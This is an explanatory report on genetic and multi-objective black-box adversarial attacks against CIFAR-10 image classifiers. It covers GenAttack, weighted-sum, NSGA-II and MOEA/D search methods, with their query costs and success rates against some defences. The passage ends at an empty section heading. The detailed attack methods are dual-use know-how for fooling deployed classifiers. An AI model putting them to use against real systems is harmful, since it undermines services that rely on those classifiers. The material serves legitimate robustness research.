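# Multi-objective genetic attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers: attack success and image realism

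## What is a genetic attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier?

A genetic attack searches for a slightly altered image that a classifier will mislabel. The attacker starts from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, makes several slightly altered copies and submits them. The copies that come closest to producing a wrong label become the parents of the next batch, and the process repeats until the classifier mislabels a copy. The attacker doesn't need to know how the classifier works internally. The method's terms, including population, generation, fitness and mutation, come from biology. CIFAR-10 is one of the standard image collections that researchers use to test these attacks.

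### The images and the classifier

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, which Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took from a larger set called 80 Million Tiny Images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). It has ten classes of 6,000 images each: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks count as neither automobiles nor trucks. Training uses 50,000 of the images, and testing uses the other 10,000.

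A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. This report uses the 0 to 1 scale for the size of a change. An attacker's search space is the set of values these numbers can take.

A classifier takes the list and returns ten probabilities that add up to 1. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, which can be barely more than 0.10 if the other nine classes share the rest evenly.

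### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it its original label. The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation. A program can easily check whether the classifier is wrong, but not what a person would see, so researchers normally cap the size of the perturbation and assume that the original label still fits. This assumption mostly holds, though *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated from a small human study that about 10% of CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, no longer fitted their original label.

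The same paper treats robustness on CIFAR-10 as an unsolved problem, even though the images are tiny and there are only ten classes. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacking language models, also lists resistance to small, size-limited perturbations among the "toy" problems that remain largely unsolved.

Attacks can be untargeted or targeted, depending on what counts as success. An untargeted attack on a picture of a frog succeeds if the classifier returns any label except "frog". A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns a particular wrong label chosen in advance, such as "ship". The targeted criterion is stricter, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack was used.

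### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction to move each of the image's 3,072 values. An attacker with black-box access sees only the classifier's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) gives the example of a model behind a web interface, where each query (one image submitted to the classifier) typically costs money. Papers on black-box attacks therefore report query counts alongside success rates.

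Some black-box attackers receive all the class probabilities and others only the winning label. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes label-only attacks as often less efficient in queries, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that they need thousands of queries, while the strongest attacks that use probabilities need dozens. An attacker who sees only the label "frog" can't tell a copy that nearly fooled the classifier from one that was nowhere close. The genetic attack below ranks its candidates by probability, so it needs the probabilities.

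### Three ways to measure a change

A cap on a perturbation requires a way to measure its size, and three norms are common. The l0 norm is the number of changed pixels. The l2 norm is the Euclidean size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many other values changed.

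They can disagree about which of two changes is the smaller, as two made-up perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image show:

| Perturbation | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every value moved by 0.05 | 1,024 | 2.77 | 0.05 |

The single white dot is the smaller change by l0 and l2, but it is twenty times larger by l-infinity. Attacks exist for each measure. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, describe one that searches for a single pixel that flips the label when changed, and in their own experiments they penalise the squared l2 norm. Krone and colleagues cap the l-infinity norm at 8/255, or about 0.031, which they call the typical budget for CIFAR-10.

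### GenAttack, step by step

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is a targeted black-box attack built around a genetic algorithm, and *MoCo-EA* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still names it as a representative of the whole family. The rival attack at the time, ZOO, estimates gradients by changing one input value at a time and observing the output. This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for the full gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. ZOO reduces that number by sampling only some of the values at each step, but it still needs many queries. GenAttack neither uses nor estimates gradients.

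The attacker starts by making six copies of the original image and adding random noise to all 3,072 values of each. The noise for each value is uniform between −0.05 and +0.05, where 0.05 is the l-infinity limit (about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale).

**Fitness.** The classifier scores each candidate, and a fitness function turns the ten probabilities into one number. Write $f(x)_t$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the target class $t$. The fitness is the logarithm of that probability minus the logarithm of all the other probabilities added together:

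$$F(x) = \log f(x)_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} f(x)_j$$

Suppose the original image shows a frog and the target is "ship". One candidate gets a ship probability of 0.05, which leaves 0.95 for the other classes, so its fitness is log(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94. Another gets 0.20, so its fitness is log(0.20/0.80), or about −1.39. Fitness reaches zero when the target has half the probability, though the attack may well succeed before then.

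Ranking by this formula gives the same order as ranking by target probability alone, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the other classes' total falls whenever the target rises. The second term, which Alzantot and colleagues explain as an incentive to push the other classes down, therefore doesn't affect the order. The formula does change the spacing between scores. Early in a run the target probability may be tiny, and an improvement from 0.001 to 0.002 adds about 0.69 to the fitness but only 0.001 to the raw probability. The next step depends on spacing, so this probably explains a good part of the benefit.

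**Selection.** Each child has two parents, and fitter candidates are more likely to be chosen. To get the selection probabilities, the algorithm divides each fitness by a constant called the temperature, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they add up to 1 (a softmax). At a temperature of 1, a draw between the two candidates above would pick the stronger one about 83% of the time.

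The temperature strongly affects this draw. The UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory's *GenAttack* (2018), the repository with the attack's original code, has a CIFAR-10 command that sets it to 0.1. At that value, the weaker candidate would win about once in 5.8 million draws. Selection then almost always picks the fittest candidate, unless another candidate's fitness is within a few tenths of the leader's.

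**Crossover.** The child takes each of its 3,072 values at random from one of its two parents, more often from the fitter one. With the 17-to-83 split, about 2,540 values would come from the 0.20 candidate and about 530 from the 0.05 candidate.

The paper and the code calculate the bias differently. The printed formula gives the first parent a share equal to its fitness divided by the sum of both fitnesses. With fitnesses of −2.94 and −1.39, this gives the weaker parent 68%, because both numbers are negative. The code instead weights the parents by their selection probabilities, which correctly favors the stronger parent, so it is the better version to use when rebuilding the attack.

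Kim and colleagues raise a more basic objection to this kind of crossover. A perturbation that works may depend on its spatial pattern, and picking values one by one from two good patterns can yield a child that has neither. Their replacement needs gradients, so a black-box attacker can't use it. GenAttack limits the harm through elitism, which passes the best candidate of each generation unchanged into the next. A bad child therefore wastes a query but cannot replace the best candidate.

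**Mutation** then gives each value of the child a 5% chance of receiving fresh random noise, which affects about 154 of the 3,072 values. The noise is again between −0.05 and +0.05 in the paper's CIFAR-10 settings. Without mutation, the search could only recombine the noise from the first generation.

**Clipping.** Crossover keeps every value within the limit because both parents were within it, but mutation can push a value past it. Suppose the limit is 0.05, and a pixel's red value was 0.40 in the original and 0.44 in the child. If mutation adds 0.03, the value becomes 0.47, and the algorithm pulls it back to 0.45. The code also keeps values within the valid range for an image.

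The five new children and the surviving leader form the next generation, and the attack repeats from the fitness step. It stops when the classifier ranks the target class highest for the leading candidate, or when the attack reaches its limit of 100,000 queries.

Six is a small population for a genetic algorithm. Alzantot and colleagues tried several sizes on 20 images and found that a bigger population needs fewer generations, but each extra member adds a query to every generation.

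### GenAttack's results on CIFAR-10

Alzantot and colleagues took 1,000 random test images that their classifier labelled correctly and gave each image one random target class. GenAttack succeeded on 96.5% of the images within the l-infinity limit of 0.05, with a median of 804 queries. ZOO succeeded on 93.3% at an equivalent distortion, with a median of 2,064,798 queries. A white-box attack on the same classifier reached 100%.

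A median of 804 queries means roughly 134 generations if all six candidates are queried each time, or about 160 if the best candidate's score is carried over from the previous generation, as it is in the code. The median covers only successful attempts. If each of the 35 or so failures ran to the cap of 100,000 queries, the failures alone would bring the average over all attempts to about 3,500. An attacker who pays per query and can't tell in advance which images the attack will fail on should take that average into account when budgeting.

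These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The classifier was only 80% accurate, compared with about 95% for the one that Krone and colleagues attack, and by 2026 the better untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 needed a median of 50 to 67 queries under a tighter limit. Running the repository's CIFAR-10 command does not reproduce the published 2018 experiment, because the command uses a population of four and mutation noise a quarter as large as the paper's.

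The results against defences have probably aged better, because they follow from how the method works. Some defences process the image before classifying it in ways that leave attackers without a usable gradient, but GenAttack doesn't need one. When the defence reduced the number of colour levels, the attack still succeeded in 93% of cases at the same limit, with a median of 2,796 queries. It reached 88% against JPEG compression, but Alzantot and colleagues had raised the limit to 0.15, which allows three times as much change per value. At this looser limit, the attack also succeeded in 70% of cases against a defence that randomly drops pixels and reconstructs the image. Because that defence returns different scores for the same input on each run, they averaged 32 queries for every fitness score and counted a success only if the target label came back three times in a row.

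### One objective and a fixed limit

GenAttack has a single objective, the target probability. Its fitness function does not include the size of the change, which only the clipping step limits. Two candidates with the same target probability are therefore equally fit, even if one alters the image far less than the other.

In practice, the attack uses nearly the largest perturbation allowed from the start. With 3,072 uniform draws between −0.05 and +0.05, at least one will almost certainly land very close to a limit, so the l-infinity norm of a starting candidate is already about 0.05. No later step in the loop reduces it, and GenAttack cannot detect when a change of 0.02 would have been enough to fool the classifier.

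The choice of limit is therefore very important, and the attacker has to make it by hand before the search starts. Zarzecki and Arabas compared a genetic algorithm with six other optimisers in untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that the limit on each value affected success more than any other factor. With no penalty on the size of the change, the genetic algorithm's success rate was 2.6% at a limit of 0.01, 24.7% at 0.1 and 57.1% at 0.2. These runs are weak evidence about genetic search itself. The optimisers had default settings, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 77 images. In all three cases every success was already present at the first count, which suggests that the initial random noise fooled the classifier and the later generations added nothing. The runs do show that a looser limit can greatly increase the success rate even before any real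 searching begins.

GenAttack's 96.5% was measured at a limit of 0.05, and a different limit would have given a different number. An attacker who wants the smallest change that still works can rerun the attack at one limit after another, using new queries each time. Alternatively, the attacker can make minimizing the size of the change a second objective of the search, which will often conflict with the first.

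## How can one search pursue several objectives?

Once the size of the change is an objective too, every candidate has two scores, and the genetic algorithm still has to decide which candidates become parents. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) writes the general problem as

$$\text{minimize } f(x) = [f_1(x), \dots, f_k(x)] \quad \text{subject to } g_i(x) \le 0$$

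where $x$ holds the values that the search may change, each $f$ is an objective and each $g$ is a constraint. The formula doesn't settle what it means to minimize a whole list of numbers at once. Attacks use at least five different answers, which can pick different winners from the same four candidates:

| Candidate | Probability of the correct class | Scaled size of the change | Classifier's answer |
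|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | Right |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | Right |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | Wrong |
| D | 0.7 | 0.7 | Right |

These made-up candidates come from an untargeted attack, so the attacker wants both numbers to be low. A size of 0 means the image is unaltered, and 1 means the largest change the attacker would consider. The classifier gets A, B and D right because the true class has a probability above 0.5, so no other class can have a higher one. It gets C wrong because the true class has a probability of 0.1 and the other nine share 0.9, so at least one of them has more than 0.1 unless all ten tie.

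### A weighted sum

The simplest way to turn two scores into one is to add them, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the probability counts:

$$F(x) = w f_1(x) + (1 - w) f_2(x)$$

Lower scores are better. At $w = 0.5$, A and C tie at 0.5, B scores 0.6 and D scores 0.7. C has the best score at higher weights and A at lower ones. A's score, $0.1 + 0.8w$, and C's score, $0.9 - 0.8w$, add up to 1, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or less. B is therefore never the best, because it scores 0.6 at every weight.

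On a plot of the two objectives, the straight line from A to C passes between B and the ideal corner. Zhang and Li (2007) explain in *MOEA/D* that weighted sums can miss points when the trade-off curve bulges away from the ideal corner like this. Weighted sums work well when the curve bulges toward that corner.

The weight also depends on the units. The l2 norm of a small change can easily exceed 1, the maximum for a probability, so equal weights on the raw numbers would let the size of the change outweigh the probability.

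Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, built a black-box attack around a weighted sum whose weight changes during the run. Their fitness, which the search maximizes, is

$$\phi = \begin{cases} p(y_1) - p(y_0) - \dfrac{\alpha}{\max Z(A^{t_0})}\, Z(A) & \text{if the classifier is wrong} \\[2ex] p(y_2) - p(y_0) & \text{if it is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $y_0$ is the correct class, $y_1$ is the class with the highest probability and $y_2$ is the runner-up. The difference in probabilities is positive for a success and negative for a failure. $Z(A)$ measures the size of the perturbation $A$. Size has no weight until the first success, which occurs in generation $t_0$. From then on, successful candidates receive a penalty of $\alpha = 3$ times their size, divided by the largest size in generation $t_0$.

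Chen and colleagues designed $Z$ themselves. It applies an S-shaped curve to each pixel's change and adds up the results. With the constants used in the attack, increasing a pixel's change from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.32 to the total, while increasing it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds less than 0.04. The idea is that a person can hardly tell a very bright dot from a slightly brighter one. In a test on ImageNet, a much larger dataset of bigger photographs, replacing the l2 norm with $Z$ in the fitness reduced the final l2 size by about a quarter for the same 5,000 queries.

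The untargeted attack succeeded on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using an average of 381 queries per image. It first fooled the classifier after an average of 78 queries, so about four-fifths of the queries went into improving images that already fooled it, mostly by making them differ less from the originals.

As printed, though, the fitness formula can rank a successful candidate last. Suppose A, B, C and D make up the generation with the first success, and only C succeeds. C has the largest change, so its penalty is the full 3 and its fitness is at most 0.8 − 3 = −2.2. The three failures have no penalty and can't score below −1, so a search that keeps the fittest would discard C. A constant bonus of 3 for every success would mostly repair the ranking. The printed rule for choosing parents is also flawed, because it divides each fitness by the total. When all the values are negative, as they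 are before the first success, this gives the worst candidate the largest share. (GenAttack's printed crossover formula has the same fault.) Given the 100% success rate, the program that Chen and colleagues ran presumably departed from at least the printed fitness formula.

The weight $\alpha$ has to be chosen by experiment. Chen and colleagues tried several values on ImageNet and settled on 3 because larger ones barely reduced the change to the image any further. They also report that on ImageNet, with $\alpha = 10$ and 54,000 queries (roughly fifteen times the usual number), the change was about a twentieth of its usual size. So the best weight seems to depend on how long the attacker can search.

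Deng, Zhang and Wang (2019), in *A multi-objective examples generation approach to fool the deep neural networks*, object that using weighted sums means solving several optimization problems, which takes extra computation, and that no choice of weights guarantees the best result on both objectives. The objection about computation is right for an attacker who wants to see the whole trade-off, because each choice of weights needs its own run. The objection about guarantees is a bit unfair, since no method can achieve the best result on both objectives when they conflict.

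### A hard limit on one objective

Instead of weighing the objectives against each other, the attacker can cap one and minimize the other:

$$\text{minimize } f_1(x) \quad \text{subject to } f_2(x) \le \varepsilon$$

GenAttack does this with an l-infinity limit. *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) does it with a cap on the l0 norm, which limits how many pixels the attack can change.

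A size limit of 0.5 leaves only A. Any limit from 0.6 to just under 0.9 selects B, because D, when the limit allows it, has a higher probability for the correct class. A limit of 0.9 selects C. A hard limit can therefore find B, which every weighted sum misses, without putting the two objectives into common units.

This has the same drawback as GenAttack, since the attacker must choose the limit beforehand or rerun the search at several limits. Bisection keeps the number of reruns low. An attacker who has succeeded at GenAttack's limit of about 13 colour steps could find the smallest whole-step limit that works in about four more runs. Some of those runs will fail, though, and a failed run can continue until it reaches the query cap.

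The attacker can instead minimize the size and make misclassification the constraint. In the example, only C qualifies. This is closer to what most attackers want, but an early generation may contain no successful candidates, and the constraint alone doesn't distinguish those that nearly succeeded from those that were far off.

### Different fitness functions at different stages

One way around this is to use the correct-class probability as the fitness until something succeeds, and then switch to the size of the change while accepting only successes:

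$$F(x) = \begin{cases} f_1(x) & \text{before the first success} \\ f_2(x), \text{ successes only} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

The first stage ranks candidate C ahead of B, D and A. C is a success, so the second stage starts from C and tries to shrink its change below 0.9.

Staged attacks are older than the multi-objective attacks. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) divides most black-box attacks that try to change few pixels into two types. One type starts with a few pixels and adds more until the classifier errs, and the other starts with an image that already fools the classifier and gradually reduces the number of changed pixels. POBA-GA also works in stages, but its second stage uses a weighted sum instead of the size of the change alone.

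Staging suits an attacker with few queries, who can stop at the first success and still have a working adversarial image. It needs no weight between the two objectives if the second stage ranks on size alone. But because the first stage does not select for size, the first success may be a heavily altered image, and small mutations of it may never lead to a much less altered one elsewhere in the search space. Starting with a population of small changes limits this risk, and Chen and colleagues do this in POBA-GA to keep perturbations from growing very large before the first success.

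### Dominance and NSGA-II

All the rules so far produce a single best candidate. A dominance-based search keeps several when there's no clear reason to prefer one. A candidate dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it is better on both objectives. None of A, B and C dominates another, because each improvement in probability comes with a larger change. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, which here is A, B and C.

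The true Pareto front is defined over all possible images, so a search can only approximate it. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) describes such a search as aiming to get as close to the true front as possible and to cover it as evenly as possible.

*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) presents NSGA-II, a nondominated sorting genetic algorithm with a mechanism for each aim. In each generation, $N$ parents produce $N$ children, and the algorithm sorts all $2N$ candidates into fronts. The first front contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates. With those set aside, the second front contains the candidates that no remaining candidate dominates, and so on. The algorithm then fills the next generation with whole fronts, starting with the first, until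 one doesn't fit.

To choose within that last front, the algorithm looks at how crowded each candidate's surroundings are. It sorts the front by each objective in turn and calculates

$$d_i = \sum_m \frac{f_m(i+1) - f_m(i-1)}{f_m^{\max} - f_m^{\min}}$$

where $i+1$ and $i-1$ are the candidate's neighbors in the order for objective $m$. Candidates with a large crowding distance $d_i$ stay, because losing them would leave a gap. The two ends of the front have only one neighbor each, and they get an infinite distance.

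In the example, B's neighbors on both objectives are A and C. They span the full range of each objective, from 0.1 to 0.9, so each objective adds 1 to B's crowding distance, for a total of 2. A and C are at the ends, so their crowding distance is infinite. NSGA-II keeps A, B and C if it has three places to fill, but drops B if it has only two.

The algorithm chooses each parent by drawing two candidates and taking the one from the better front, or the less crowded one if both are from the same front. Neither this step nor the sorting needs weights for the objectives. Rescaling an objective doesn't affect which candidates dominate which, and the crowding formula already rescales each objective.

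### Decomposition and MOEA/D

Zhang and Li's MOEA/D, which stands for multiobjective evolutionary algorithm based on decomposition, also looks for a whole front, but it does so by solving many single-objective problems side by side. Each problem $j$ has its own pair of weights $\lambda^j$ and, in the usual version, scores a candidate with the Tchebycheff formula:

$$g(x \mid \lambda^j, z^*) = \max_i \; \lambda_i^j \, |f_i(x) - z_i^*|$$

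The ideal point $z^*$ combines the best value of each objective, even if no single candidate achieves them all. Among the four candidates it is (0.1, 0.1), with the probability from C and the size from A. The formula measures how far a candidate falls short of the ideal on each objective and multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight. The score is the larger of the two results, so lower is better.

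| Weights (probability, size) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | **0.08** | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.40 | **0.25** | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.72 | 0.45 | **0.08** | 0.54 |

B wins whenever the weight on probability is between about 0.38 and 0.62, which includes equal weights. D never wins. Zhang and Li give the general result that, for every point on the Pareto front, some set of weights makes that point the best by the Tchebycheff formula. A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this. However, the weighted sum did better in their tests on a knapsack-packing problem.

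Before the run, the attacker chooses a set of evenly spread weight pairs, such as (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.99). The algorithm keeps one current image for each pair and treats the nearest pairs as neighbors, since similar weights should have similar solutions. For each pair in turn, it picks two neighbors' images as parents, makes a child by crossover and mutation, and queries the classifier. If the child beats the best value so far on either objective, the algorithm updates the ideal point. The child then replaces any neighbor's image that scores worse than the child under that neighbor's weights.

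The user must also choose the number of neighbors. If there are too few, the parents are nearly identical and the child explores nothing new, but a neighborhood that is too large may supply parents that are poor solutions to the problem at hand. Zhang and Li used 20 neighbors in a population of 100 when they compared the method with NSGA-II on two-objective test functions.

### When much of the front consists of failures

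An attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the image, so lowering the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 gains the attacker nothing if the label stays the same. The general-purpose algorithms treat every point on the front as a reasonable compromise, which suits a car designer trading cost against weight but not an attacker. Of the three candidates on the example's front, A and B fail to fool the classifier, even though B is the balanced choice that weighted sums miss and the Tchebycheff method finds.

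The unaltered image is always at one end of the front because it is the only image with zero change, so no other image can dominate it. If it enters an NSGA-II population, its infinite crowding distance keeps it there in every generation. Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, point out that it would also survive on the edge of the front throughout a MOEA/D run.

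Failed attacks also use up search effort. With evenly spaced weights, about 62% of the MOEA/D problems in the example would have A or B as their best image. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) saw this in practice in *PICA*. They ran NSGA-II on ImageNet photographs with correct-class probability and l2 norm as the two objectives, and only a few of the images on the resulting fronts fooled the classifier.

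The search may benefit from keeping some failed images that almost fool the classifier. A lightly altered one may need only one more good mutation, and its descendants could fool the classifier with a smaller change than C's. But few images at the end of the front near the unaltered image come this close.

The threshold can also make a weighted sum miss the smallest successful change, which is usually the one the attacker wants. As the change grows, the probability of the correct class may well follow an S-shaped curve, staying near 1 at first and then falling steeply around the point where the label flips. The first half of such a curve bulges outward, so the best weighted score would go either to the unaltered image or to one somewhat past the flip. POBA-GA should be less prone to this because it penalizes the size of the change only among successes.

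**A constraint** is the standard remedy in the Pareto methods. Deb and colleagues provide for it by redefining dominance with three rules:

- A candidate that meets the constraints beats one that doesn't.
- If both break them, the one with the smaller violation wins.
- If both meet them, ordinary dominance applies.

Suppose the attacker requires a correct-class probability below 0.2, a limit that Suzuki and colleagues use in one experiment. C meets the limit, while B misses it by 0.4, D by 0.5 and A by 0.7, so the order is C, B, D, A. The balanced candidate no longer ties with the successful one, and when every candidate fails, the search can still favor those closest to the limit. In a ten-class problem, a limit of 0.2 doesn't guarantee a misclassification, since the other nine classes could have less than 0.1 each. It would be more exact to use the gap between the correct class's probability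 and the highest probability among the other classes.

Once the population contains several successful images, the third rule determines what kind of front the search produces. If the rule keeps both probability and size as objectives, the front runs from barely successful images with small changes to confidently misclassified ones with larger changes. If it keeps only size, there is no trade-off.

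Williams and Li redefine dominance with a **priority rule**. A success beats a failure. Between two successes, the one with the smaller l2 norm wins, and between two failures, the one with the lower classifier loss wins. This puts all the candidates in a single order, apart from ties, so each front normally holds just one candidate, even though the search still uses the sorting step from NSGA-II.

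### Picking one image

A front is a set of solutions, but an attack normally submits one image. Wang and colleagues choose the image with the smallest l2 norm among those that fool the classifier. In the example, this rule selects C, even though C has the largest change of the four. Deng and colleagues add a filtering step that selects one perturbation from the evolved set. Suzuki and colleagues leave the choice to a person, who can consider the picture's content.

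If the final rule is "the smallest successful change", the attacker could have searched for that from the start with a constraint or a priority rule. The rest of the front is then useful only to the extent that its diversity helped the search. A full front is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what they want, such as a researcher studying how fast a classifier's confidence falls as the change grows, or an attacker who wants to compare several successful images by eye.

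### What the methods cost

Adding perturbation size as an objective doesn't add any queries per candidate, because the attacker has both images and can measure the difference without the classifier. The total number of queries rises because covering a Pareto front takes a larger population and a longer run. The examples below used different images, classifiers and definitions of success, so they show roughly how many queries each attack used but can't be used to rank the methods.

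| Method | Main settings | Result of one run | Example | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The limit | One image | GenAttack, CIFAR-10, targeted | 804 (median of successes) |
| Weighted sum in stages | The weight, the size measure, when to switch | One image | Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, untargeted | 381 (average), of which 78 to the first success |
| NSGA-II | Population size, length of run | A front | Wang and colleagues, ImageNet, untargeted | 10,000 |
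| MOEA/D | Weight pairs, number of neighbors, scaling of objectives | A front | Suzuki and colleagues, CIFAR-10, untargeted | About 100,000 |

The last figure follows from a population of 500 and 1,000 generations, with new candidates for about a fifth of the population in each generation. Most of the gap between the two Pareto attacks comes from these settings rather than the algorithms. With equal populations, the standard versions of MOEA/D and NSGA-II create the same number of new candidates per generation. Zhang and Li found that MOEA/D ran about twice as fast as NSGA-II on two-objective problems and more than eight times as fast on three-objective ones, but it saved time on sorting and comparing candidates, which would not reduce the bill of an attacker who pays per query.

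Repeating a weighted-sum or hard-limit search with different settings can also build a Pareto front. At POBA-GA's average query count, 10,000 queries would allow about 26 runs on a CIFAR-10 image. That may well be enough to show the trade-off among successful attacks, so a Pareto search doesn't necessarily use fewer queries, even for someone who wants the whole front.

### "Multiple fitness functions" need not mean a Pareto search

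The phrase "multiple fitness functions" can accurately describe several kinds of genetic algorithm. A staged attack uses two functions, one after the other. A weighted sum may have several terms that a paper describes as separate functions. Another family alternates between objectives when assigning fitness, and Zhang and Li give VEGA (the vector evaluation genetic algorithm) as an example. MOEA/D has one function for each pair of weights, and it does search for a Pareto front.

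The selection step determines whether an algorithm explores a trade-off between objectives or searches for a single best image. It explores a trade-off if it can keep two candidates because each is better on a different objective, or if it maintains separate winners for many different weights. If it always reduces the scores to one ranking, it is searching for a single best image, and its success rate depends on the weights, limits or priorities behind that ranking. A paper with "multi-objective" in its title may still use a single ranking, as Williams and Li's does.

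## What have multi-objective searches over pixels achieved on CIFAR-10?

Researchers have run multi-objective searches over pixels since 2019 but have published few success rates for CIFAR-10. The clearest come from Williams and Li, whose untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts, fooled a conventionally trained classifier on 91.5% of images. However, their attack ranks its candidates in a single order. When they replaced its ranking rule with ordinary Pareto dominance, untargeted success fell only to 87.3%, but targeted success fell from 86.5% to 9%. Most of the other studies used a single CIFAR-10 image or a different dataset.

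### The first attacks

Suzuki and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt to design adversarial examples by evolutionary multi-objective optimization. The closest rival is MOEA-APGA, the attack by Deng and colleagues. The paper by Suzuki's group is also dated 2020, but *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024) lists it in the proceedings of the 2019 Congress on Evolutionary Computation. The IEEE's archive dates that congress to June 10–13, 2019, about two weeks before MOEA-APGA's conference on June 23–25. These dates support the claim to be first, but the two groups must have been working at the same time.

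MOEA-APGA is a targeted attack that treats fooling the classifier and hiding the change as separate objectives. Deng and colleagues tried four ways of perturbing an image, all on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An MNIST image is 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so it has 784 values, about a quarter as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on colour photographs.

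A second version followed in December 2019, in *An Adversarial Attack Based on Multi-objective Optimization in the Black-Box Scenario* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020). They wrote that inefficiency had made attacks on colour datasets infeasible. They changed the objective function and how the population evolves, and reported a higher success rate than ZOO with fewer queries. ZOO was a weak baseline by then, because GenAttack had already beaten it by a wide margin on CIFAR-10.

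*An efficient general black-box adversarial attack approach based on multi-objective optimization* (2021) describes multi-objective evolution as very effective on small images but still inefficient on larger colour ones. To reduce the number of values to search, its attack changes whole blocks of pixels by a random step.

### Three sets of objectives

Suzuki and colleagues used MOEA/D with three sets of objectives. In the table, $I$ is the original image, $\rho$ is the perturbation, $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $\tau_i$ is a rotation. The l1 norm, $\lVert\rho\rVert_1$, is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.

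| Purpose | Objectives, all minimized | Main constraint | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade confidence against size | $p(I+\rho)$ and the size of $\rho$ | $p(I+\rho) < 0.4$ | Six from ImageNet |
| Trade few large changes against many small ones | $\lVert\rho\rVert_0$ and $\lVert\rho\rVert_1$ | $p(I+\rho) < 0.2$ | One from CIFAR-10 |
| Survive rotation | Mean and standard deviation of $p(\tau_i(I+\rho))$, and the size of $\rho$ | $p(I+\rho) < 0.1$ and mean below 0.5 | The same one from CIFAR-10 |

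The first set of experiments, on the basic trade-off, did not use CIFAR-10. Both CIFAR-10 experiments attacked a single picture of a frog. The classifier was a small network with two sets of convolution layers, trained for ten epochs (passes through the training data) on 45,000 images. Such a network is probably much easier to fool than the 95%-accurate classifiers in more recent tests.

The second set of objectives covers the range between gradient attacks, which usually change every pixel slightly, and earlier evolutionary attacks, which changed one or a few pixels a lot. The final front contained images with 15 to more than 400 changed pixels. The classifier gave the original image a 99.3% probability of being a frog. It classified three images from the front as deer, with probabilities of 50.3%, 45.9% and 41.8%.

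Some of this variety came from the initial population, which had eight groups, ranging from changes of up to 200 colour steps in 0.5% of the pixels to changes of up to 16 steps in 95% of them. The search therefore started with both sparse and dense changes and had to refine them.

The result is a Pareto front for one image of a frog, so it doesn't give a success rate or show how much the front varies between images or runs. More recent studies repeat their runs for this reason. Zarzecki and Arabas, for example, attack each image 100 times with each optimizer, using a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations.

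The rotation experiment gives a better reason to use several objectives. Suppose one altered image has a correct-class probability of 0 at eight angles and 0.9 at a ninth, and another has 0.12 at all nine. The first has the lower mean, 0.10, but the classifier gets it right at one angle. The standard deviations are about 0.28 and 0, so adding the standard deviation as an objective lets the second image survive. A low standard deviation is useless by itself, since an image that the classifier always gets right may also have one, but the constraint on the mean excludes such images. Minimizing the highest correct-class probability at any angle would have been more direct.

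Suzuki and colleagues picked one image from the resulting front and rotated it in steps of 15 degrees from −60 to +60. The frog probability never rose above 5.9% and averaged 2.4% over the nine angles, compared with 75.3% for the unaltered picture. The classifier already mistook the unaltered frog for a cat at −60 and −45 degrees, but it misclassified the frog at the other seven angles only after the attack. The search required many queries because it ran for 2,000 generations and queried the classifier separately for each rotation it tested of every candidate.

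Neither experiment included a single-objective search for comparison. Suzuki and colleagues say that their method is not guaranteed to produce better adversarial examples than earlier ones. Their Pareto search did produce a range of different attacks on one image in a single run.

### Searching frequencies

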